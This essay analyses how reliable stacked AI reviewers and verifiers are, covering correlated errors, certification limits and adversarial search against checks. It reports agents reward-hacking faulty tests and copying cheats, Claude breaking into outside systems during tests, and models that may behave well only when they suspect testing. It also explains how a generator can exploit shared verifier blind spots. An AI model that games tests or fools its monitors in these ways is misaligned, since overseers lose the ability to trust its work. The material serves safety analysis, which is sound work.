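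Checking every node restores this tree's reliability. With four levels of splitting, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. If each node errs with probability at most 1 in 12,100 when its inputs are correct, the chance of any error in the tree is at most 1%. With the same reviewers and an initial accuracy of 55%, the odds law shows that seven acceptances per node are enough to reach that error rate. Another level of splitting would triple the number of nodes but require only one more reviewer per node. The checked tree takes about 8,400 calls, including rejected attempts, compared with 121 for an unchecked tree, which almost never succeeds.

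This is von Neumann's plan of correcting errors before each step of the computation. It works only if reviewers can check each part on its own. The planner in *Maestro Order* rejects any split whose parts the system can't check separately, because such a split adds places where errors can occur but no way to detect them.

### How far the analogy with circuits goes

Aksu presents Λ = 1 and p = ½ as the counterparts of the fault-tolerance thresholds. They are real critical values, but the requirement they set is very weak. A reviewer's verdict carries at least a little information unless Λ = 1, where the reviewer accepts correct and wrong work equally often.

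The thresholds for circuits are stricter because the parts that correct errors also make them. Hajek and Weller's limit of 1/6 for three-input gates applies when the gates that take the majority are as noisy as the rest. If an error-free program took the majorities instead, as the jury theorem assumes, repetition could protect a stored bit at any error rate below ½.

Without the error-free program, the model that reports the overall verdict limits the system's reliability, as the last gate does in a circuit. If that model misreports the verdict 1% of the time, the system accepts at least 1% of wrong work and at most 99% of correct work, so its likelihood ratio is at most 99. For the coding agent's changes, this leaves an error of at least 0.8%.

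Aksu also points out that a reviewer with Λ below 1 is useful, because one can reverse its verdicts. Reversal would also work for voters who choose between two answers and are right less than half the time, although Aksu does not apply it to them. But somebody has to know that the reviewer is worse than chance. If a reviewer is right 45% of the time, it takes about 950 pieces of work with known answers to show with 99.9% confidence that it is worse than chance, which is also the number of votes needed at 55% accuracy. Those answers have to come from outside the system. A reviewer may also be better than chance on most code and worse than chance on one kind of bug, and then reversing all its verdicts does more harm than good.

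*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies a model closer to a circuit, because the verifiers and the connections between agents can fail too. The task consists of many linked claims, such as the steps of a proof. One agent judges each claim, and verifiers check small groups of claims together. If a group passes, every claim in it is correct. If it fails, the verifier can identify the faulty claim only after other checks have cleared the rest of the group. Claims cleared in one group therefore help locate errors in others, much as some error-correcting codes use known data to fill in lost data.

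Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik establish a threshold for this kind of recovery that depends separately on how often agents abstain, how often verifiers return no verdict and how often messages get lost. All three failures leave an answer missing. In their model, every verdict that arrives is correct, so the threshold covers verifiers that time out but not verifiers that accept wrong work.

### Three systems that use repeated checks

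Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* describes a system in which one model writes a reply and several copies of a checker judge it. If the number of approvals falls below an adjustable threshold, the model writes a new reply.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Checkers approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. In the second test, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 was supposed to keep a password secret, but a trick question got it to reveal something about the password in 22% of its replies. Checkers approved 95% of the safe replies and 18% of the leaks.

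With six checkers, the share of bad replies among 1,000 accepted ones fell to 15.6% in the first test and 3.2% in the second. A calculation that treats all bad replies alike had predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. The paper gives the acceptance threshold as four approvals out of six, but these predictions fit a threshold of three. The second prediction was too low, probably because some leaks pass the checkers more often than others and so make up more of the leaks accepted. An estimate that gave each sampled reply its own approval rate predicted 4.2% for the second test.

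Watts and Sokol also estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost between 41 and 160 times as much as an unchecked reply. This is a long extrapolation from 100 sampled replies in one task and 50 in the other. Their proof that the failure rate falls exponentially assumes that, of all possible replies, the one checkers approve most often is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. If the most approved reply is bad, a large panel with a high approval threshold will select it.

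*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr for office work such as checking invoices. A planner breaks a job into small actions, and cheap models from different companies carry out each action five times in total. Software groups answers with similar meanings, and the system accepts the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, it collects up to 13 answers. According to the paper, the error rate falls from 5% per action to 0.11% with five answers and to 3.4 per million with up to 13.

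These figures were calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, they follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes the 5% error rate and independent errors. For 13 answers, the formula gives about one error per million, not 3.4. The higher figure is the target of Six Sigma, the manufacturing quality-control method after which Patel and colleagues named the system.

One figure that does seem to come from running the system fits the assumptions badly. About 11% of actions led to a close vote, but if each of the five answers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more would be wrong only 2.3% of the time. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the models may have tended to make errors on the same actions. The paper reports an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. At that correlation, its formula guarantees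 only that the error rate is below about 0.4%, a bound more than a thousand times the advertised rate.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence, because it reports a complete run. A small model, gpt-4.1-mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without any errors in the finished solution. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Separate calls to the model voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

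A lead of k votes works like k acceptances. If the model gives the correct move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move, the odds that the winning move is correct are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This is the odds law with Λ = p/(1 − p) and initial odds of one. The model's accuracy was roughly 99.9% when its replies were short. At that accuracy, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a million moves without an error, and a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

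The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, and every move had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such cases when they allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. They therefore discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because they suspected that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in such replies. This removed some of the shared errors.

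One move still needed 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, but the correct move eventually won. If the model had chosen the wrong move more often than the correct one, extra votes would only have made the wrong move more likely to win, and one such error in a million moves would have ruined the solution.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every call received the strategy and the exact position of the disks, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each position had one correct next move, so correct answers matched exactly and a simple program could count them. Most moves were about equally hard, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks rose. Patel and colleagues similarly require each action to be too small to divide further and to have a single correct output. Watts and Sokol's method applies more widely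 because the checkers vote on whether to approve a reply, so two good replies can look quite different.

Meyerson and colleagues expect more difficulty with what they call insights, such as coming up with the strategy. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to break down a multiplication problem, and they got about 95% of answers right for pairs of six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single right answer, while there may be many good plans for restructuring a large program, and counting votes on them requires a way to decide which plans are the same.

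## How independent are the errors of AI verifiers, and can anyone measure it?

In the last section's example, five independent reviewers cut the coding agent's error from 45% to 0.08%. But real AI reviewers often share training data and a developer. They also all read the same change, including any misleading comments, so several can be wrong at once.

### Errors with a common cause

Let S stand for everything that affects all the reviewers together, such as how deceptive a change looks or a gap in the data they all learned from. Suppose that for a given S the reviewers err independently, each with accuracy p(S). In a large panel, the share of correct votes settles close to p(S), so the majority is right if p(S) is above ½ and wrong if it is below. As the panel grows,

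P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

(leaving aside the case where p(S) is exactly ½). The number of reviewers does not appear on the right-hand side, so this is an error floor.

Most studies measure shared causes through the correlation γ between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)γ), compared with v/n for independent votes. In that sense n correlated votes are worth only

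n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, ten votes are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. No panel with that correlation is worth more than ten.

This effective size describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. The table compares four hypothetical panels in which each reviewer is right 80% of the time on average.

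| Accuracy on different changes | Correlation γ | Maximum effective size | Majority error in a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every change | 0 | No limit | 0% |
| 67% on half of changes, 93% on the other half | 0.1 | 10 | 0% |
| 30% on 6% of changes, 83% on the rest | 0.1 | 10 | 6% |
| 0% on 20% of changes, 100% on the rest | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The two middle panels have the same average accuracy and the same correlation, but only one has an error floor that adding reviewers can't lower. Where accuracy varies between 67% and 93%, correlation only increases the number of reviewers needed. Getting the error below one in a thousand takes about 105 reviewers, compared with 39 independent reviewers under the same bound. Where accuracy drops to 30% on some changes, a large panel is almost certain to get those changes wrong.

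Correlation also does limited harm if it is confined to small groups of reviewers. A hundred reviewers made up of fifty identical pairs are as reliable as fifty independent ones, so the error still goes to zero as pairs are added, but reaching a given error rate takes twice as many reviewers. Reliability is capped if any two reviewers have the same positive correlation however many reviewers there are.

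Shared errors have an odd effect when every reviewer has to approve a change. Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones, as before, but 5% of wrong changes fool every reviewer and each reviewer independently accepts about 16% of the rest.

| Acceptances required | Error if all errors are independent | Error with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
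| 2 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 11% |
| 10 | Below 0.0001% | 28% |

After three acceptances, requiring approval from each further reviewer raises the share of accepted changes that are wrong, because the wrong changes in the blind spot always pass while each reviewer rejects another fifth of the correct ones. Accepting a change when, say, half of a large panel approves avoids this loss of correct changes but still leaves an error of 3.9%.

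### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers ran into shared errors long before AI reviewers existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority output. They reasoned that if the teams worked independently, their bugs would be independent too.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together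 on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of those cases.

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two programs fail together on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

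P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The two failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard. For example, suppose programs fail on one input in a thousand on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. If instead a tenth of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. Here the input plays the role of S.

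Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. So in principle, deliberately different programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Whether AI models differ in this way has to be measured.

### What the 2026 measurements found

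Two studies from 2025 had already given reasons to doubt that models' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al.) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

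*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven companies. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with most of them. Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6.

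The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed on a label, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% the jury theorem would give. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

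These tasks probably exaggerate the problem. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, and when people split 52 to 48, judges who side with the 48 are not clearly wrong. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. But a different task, choosing the better of two replies, gave an effective size of 2.0, which is almost the same.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used questions with known answers and tasks closer to oversight. Twenty-eight models voted to approve or reject factual claims, answers to trick questions, solutions to mathematics problems, and 357 short programs. Of the programs, 157 contained a planted bug that made them fail an official test. Each model judged every item four times, once with randomness switched off and three times with it on, for 174,384 votes in total.

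In their model, each reviewer forms a hidden score for an item, partly from a factor common to all reviewers and partly from private noise, and approves if the score falls on the right side of a cutoff. The correlation between two hidden scores is ρ. For reviewers with accuracy p above ½, the error of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the floor is 0.4%. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, it is 14%, not much better than the 20% error of a single reviewer.

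Li and Hai found that ρ, the correlation between hidden scores, averaged about 0.6 between models from different companies. For reviewers with 80% accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their votes, which is close to what Kohli found on quite different tasks. But the range was wide, and the floor would be anywhere from 4% to 18% between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the open models Li and Hai tested.

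When the same model judged an item again, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. In the terms of the first section, κ is close to zero and the errors are almost purely systematic. A reviewer that misunderstands a program tends to misunderstand it the same way every time. Repeated calls to one model did help in the Towers of Hanoi run, but most errors there were slips in following clear instructions.

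Li and Hai also found that the correlation between reviewers' errors can differ between good and bad items. If wrong acceptances are more correlated than wrong rejections, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by most of the panel, as in the blind-spot example above.

The independence assumption was still useful in their study. They used half of the items to choose how many approvals a panel should require, and tested the choice on the other half. Choosing the number as if errors were independent, but taking into account which mistakes were worse, reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Including the measured correlations brought the reduction to 16%. Assuming independence can therefore work tolerably well for setting up a panel of five, even if it would be very misleading about what a panel of fifty would achieve.

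Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 90.5% of the time. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If 15 voters with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. When models answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

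At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Manrique and colleagues that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot extract it. Flaws in the benchmark also caused a few of the shared failures, since some questions referred to documents that the models had not received.

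### Do different models fail differently?

An obvious remedy is to mix models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. For two reviewers who wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and whose errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

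p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the rate at which both accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula shows why the gain is so small. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims, independent reviewers both accept 4%. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. A slightly less accurate partner from another company can easily offset this reduction.

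The company that made a model is a poor predictor of how the model fails. After adjusting for ability, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models of the same family make more similar mistakes. In the Colombian data, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet, and answers were more alike among models of similar ability than among models from the same company.

Choosing models by how they behave works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of replies compress together, after correcting for length and the characters they contain. If two models' replies compress poorly together, this suggests the models build them differently. On ten unrelated benchmarks, models that differed more by this measure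 gave the same wrong answer less often.

Groups of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability, and slightly more correct ones. Choosing groups this way needs no labelled data, but their errors were still far from independent. All five members were wrong together on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in the other groups. When four of the five had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

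In some pools, combining models also beats the best single model. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models and got 76.9% of 1,560 questions right, two points more than the best model alone. Their method used each model's full spread of answers and gave better models more weight. A plain majority vote scored about 63%, so some of a panel's loss comes from giving weak voters equal weight. But Kohli's nine judges were of similar ability, and smarter ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

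Once the judges are good, adding more can improve accuracy very little. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that juries of three small models added 0.06% to an accuracy of about 89%.

The size of the correlation depends on the task, so a measurement on one kind of work is weak evidence of the correlation on another. On the Six Sigma Agent's small office tasks, for example, the correlation was only 0.08.

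### Reviewers that see each other's work

Agents can become dependent through shared training or shared questions, and also by reading one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this last cause in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

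The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code just to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

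Multiplying these agents' individual error rates would seriously underestimate how often they all cheat. Each agent cheats 7% of the time when measured alone, so if their errors were independent, five agents would all cheat on about one problem in 600,000. But once one cheat is in the record, nearly all of the agents cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, almost all of them after reading that the reviewer had rejected it. The record may have served as instructions, since it contained working code that passed the test. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

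Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No agent in the networks cheated on its second problem. A fresh agent that took over a new problem with only written notes from an agent that had seen a cheat cheated only slightly more than usual. Starting each reviewer with a clean context therefore seems a sensible precaution, and Wang's team does this for the agent that rereads a change.

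These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, so the experiments do not show that a lenient verdict spreads among reviewers in the same way. Laddha and colleagues had three small models judge a solution separately, then criticise each other's reasoning and revise their own for up to five rounds. This made the models less accurate than leaving them alone in every configuration tested.

### How much testing would settle it?

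A few dozen changes with known answers are enough to show that a reviewer who accepts 80% of correct work and 20% of wrong work is better than chance, and so above the threshold on average. But measuring average performance does not test whether errors are independent, or whether the reviewer beats chance on every question.

One could ignore the components and test the whole system. Suppose it makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate above p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

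n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

For an error rate of one in a million, that means about three million trials without an error. If one error turns up, the number rises to about 4.7 million. If a person takes ten minutes to check the right answer for each trial, three million trials take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 working years.

Certifying the false-acceptance rate α requires all three million trials to use changes that are known to be wrong and that resemble those the system will review in use. At September's rate, Anthropic's main repository takes about 100 days to receive three million changes of any kind, and a new model may well have replaced the reviewers by then.

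Engineers of safety-critical systems have long known about this difficulty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that should fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test. They argued that engineers could test several versions separately to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates only if the versions failed independently, and that establishing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the overall failure rate directly.

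Their argument applies almost unchanged to AI reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each pass one wrong change in a thousand, which about 3,000 error-free trials each would roughly establish. If their errors are independent, a wrong change gets past both reviewers one time in a million. But suppose they share a blind spot that contains one wrong change in 100,000. Then eleven in a million get past both, eleven times the rate expected under independence, although the correlation between their errors is only 0.01. A sample of 1,000 items, like Kohli's, is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. A 95% chance of seeing even one change from the blind spot requires testing about 300,000 wrong changes.

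Large correlations like those in the studies above are therefore easy to find, but it is hard to detect the small ones that would still prevent an error rate of one in a million. Google's quantum computing group could find an error floor at one in three billion cycles because its experiment ran for billions of cycles and the group knew what the stored value should have been. For most of the work that people want AI to check, the correct answers aren't known in advance.

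Errors that nobody notices also count as successes, as with the reverted changes in the first section. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case. A misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, and the company searched for tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. An AI agent helped select about 141,000 transcripts, and the scan found three incidents. The selection had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

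Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but the number of transcripts alone does not bound how many incidents were missed. If a check notices a fraction d of errors, a clean run must be about 1/d times as long to support the same bound. With d at a third, Clinton's estimate for Anthropic's automated checks, the three million trials become nine million, and d itself has to be estimated.

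### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Since labels are the expensive part, several methods try to do without them. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works from how often reviewers agree. Take three reviewers who answer yes or no, each equally accurate on both kinds of question. If reviewer i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If errors are independent, the rate at which reviewers i and j agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. From the three pairs it follows that

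a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose each pair agrees 68% of the time, so that every c is 0.36. Then a₁ is 0.6 and the first reviewer's accuracy is 80%, and nobody had to know a single right answer. (An accuracy of 20% fits equally well, so one has to assume that the reviewers are better than chance.)

Rozza and colleagues applied a version of this method to their nine small models, and it did about as well as the same voting rule with weights learned from labelled questions. They also prove that with three or more possible answers, the agreement pattern determines the models' reliabilities without assuming that any model beats chance. The method looks good for deciding which models to trust in a mixed pool.

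The formula cannot detect shared errors, because it assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Its accuracy estimate rises as the reviewers share more errors. Suppose the three reviewers are each right 80% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli's did on average. Any two of them then agree about 80% of the time, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 89%. If their errors coincided completely, they would always agree and the formula would give 100%.

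Gorbett and colleagues avoid that assumption by asking about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A reviewer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two reviewers that each accept both share an error. Counting such cases gives a lower bound on the rate at which the two accept false claims together. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method gave a lower bound of 11% without any labels.

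A lower bound can show that a pair of reviewers is bad, but it cannot show that the pair is good. If both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one, they are perfectly consistent and the method detects nothing. Training models to be consistent will push the bound towards zero even if they still share just as many errors. Gorbett and colleagues show that no better lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions. Under the same conditions, the best upper bound is the rate at which both reviewers accept the same claim, which treats every claim they both accepted as false.

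They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accept. Given one false claim and one true claim, it rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Random guessing would score 50%. Such a detector could point people to doubtful claims, but it could not certify that the rest were true.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

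Companies already have to make such judgements about their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, but it does not base this on a single measured error rate. It gives four arguments that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. These draw on experience with earlier models, experience with models that staff deliberately trained to be misaligned, how the current models were trained, and the results of an alignment assessment.

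Four weak arguments can together make a strong one, as four acceptances can, if they do not fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could undermine both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models, and the four arguments would then provide less support than four independent ones.

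METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

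Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review's reasoning is still useful. If a system is safe because its components cannot yet do much damage, nobody needs to know how reliable the checks are. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and an estimate of the checks' reliability would then have to replace it.

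Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outside auditors "verifying" safety claims.

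More access does not necessarily resolve the matter. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, for which Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold in advance. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

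## What changes when a component works against the check?

The calculations so far assume that verifiers make mistakes by accident. Several verifiers may share a mistake, but nobody is looking for it. This assumption can fail in two ways. First, the system under review may search for wrong work that the verifiers accept, either because somebody wants it to or because its training rewards it for passing. Second, some of the verifiers may be untrustworthy.

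### The worst-case false-acceptance rate

The false-acceptance rate α is an average over the wrong outputs a verifier usually sees. Aksu also defines α†, the highest false-acceptance rate that any source of wrong outputs can achieve. A generator that picks wrong outputs the verifier is likely to accept can raise the rate as far as α†. By the odds law, an acceptance is then guaranteed to multiply the odds that the output is correct by at least β/α†, not β/α.

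The reviewers from earlier sections have β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. If one kind of wrong change gets past each of them 60% of the time, the guaranteed likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.33, and bringing the coding agent's error below one in a thousand takes 24 acceptances instead of five. If α† is 0.8 instead of 0.6, acceptance may carry no information. Reversing the verdicts can help when a verifier happens to be worse than chance, but not here, because the generator can switch to wrong outputs that the verifier rejects.

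Aksu concludes that the odds law carries over unchanged as long as β/α† stays above 1 for every verifier. This is a little too generous, because a hostile generator also controls the odds before review. If it submits only wrong work, everything the verifiers accept is wrong. The overseer can still bound how often wrong work passes. With k verifiers whose remaining errors are random and independent, the rate is at most α† to the power k per attempt, so the overall risk also depends on the number of attempts.

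An exploit can also get an agent more approvals while acceptance is still informative. The coding agent is right 55% of the time, so its honest changes pass one reviewer 53% of the time. It would get more approvals by submitting a kind of wrong change that passes 60% of the time. On harder tasks, where the agent is right only 10% of the time, its honest changes pass 26% of the time, so an exploit would only have to pass more often than that.

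### A thousand tries

Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of typical wrong outputs, and a generator tries 1,000 wrong outputs on it. The verifier will accept about ten, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99.99%. This is true whether the verifier's errors are random or come from a fixed set of exploitable outputs. The two cases differ when more verifiers check the same outputs.

| | Random errors | Same blind spot | Separate blind spots |
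|---|---|---|---|
| α† for one verifier | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs that pass one verifier | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that pass two | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Wrong outputs that pass all five | 0.0000001 | 10 | 0.0000001 |

If errors are random, three verifiers are enough to keep the chance of any wrong output passing at about one in a thousand, and five are enough if the generator tries a million outputs. The number of verifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, so the threshold condition still holds when the generator searches for an output that passes.

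If five verifiers share a blind spot, the last four add no protection against it, because they accept the same bad outputs as the first. The generator can also reuse any output it finds that exploits the blind spot.

Separate blind spots help because a wrong output has to fall into all five at once to pass, even though each verifier is exploitable on its own. This protection depends on the overlap being extremely small. If one wrong output in a thousand falls into all five blind spots, a search through 1,000 wrong outputs finds at least one 63% of the time, and a much smaller overlap would be hard to detect.

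### Proof checkers and learned verifiers

Some verifiers keep α† low by design. A proof checker, such as the core of the proof language Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong proof always contains a step that breaks a rule, and searching or rewording can't change that. So, barring bugs, the checker's false-acceptance rate is close to zero whoever wrote the proof.

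The guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used to train language models. One study audited five benchmarks of formal proofs and reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. In another, a system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A checker's α† can be very low for "this proof establishes this statement" and much higher for "the original claim is true".

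Learned verifiers have no such rule. Training fits them to a sample of outputs, which keeps their average error down on similar outputs but doesn't limit their maximum error. Testing on random outputs doesn't limit it either. If a verifier rejects all of 300 randomly chosen wrong outputs, α is probably below 1%, but α† could still be 100%. One study that Gupta and Joshi review tested judges on replies that contained no answer. One open model accepted these replies 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time, but larger judges were not reliably safer.

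Software tests lie somewhere in between, because they follow fixed rules but cover only part of what a program should do. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated search found known-wrong fixes that passed the tests for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. Repairing the tests is also hard, since 61.9% of the repaired tests that language models wrote rejected the correct fix.

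### Trying again until something passes

The mildest form of selection is to sample answers until the verifier accepts one. The generator learns nothing between attempts, but the filter still favours whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that an imperfect verifier therefore caps the accuracy of resampling, however much computing power is available. More attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted answer, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

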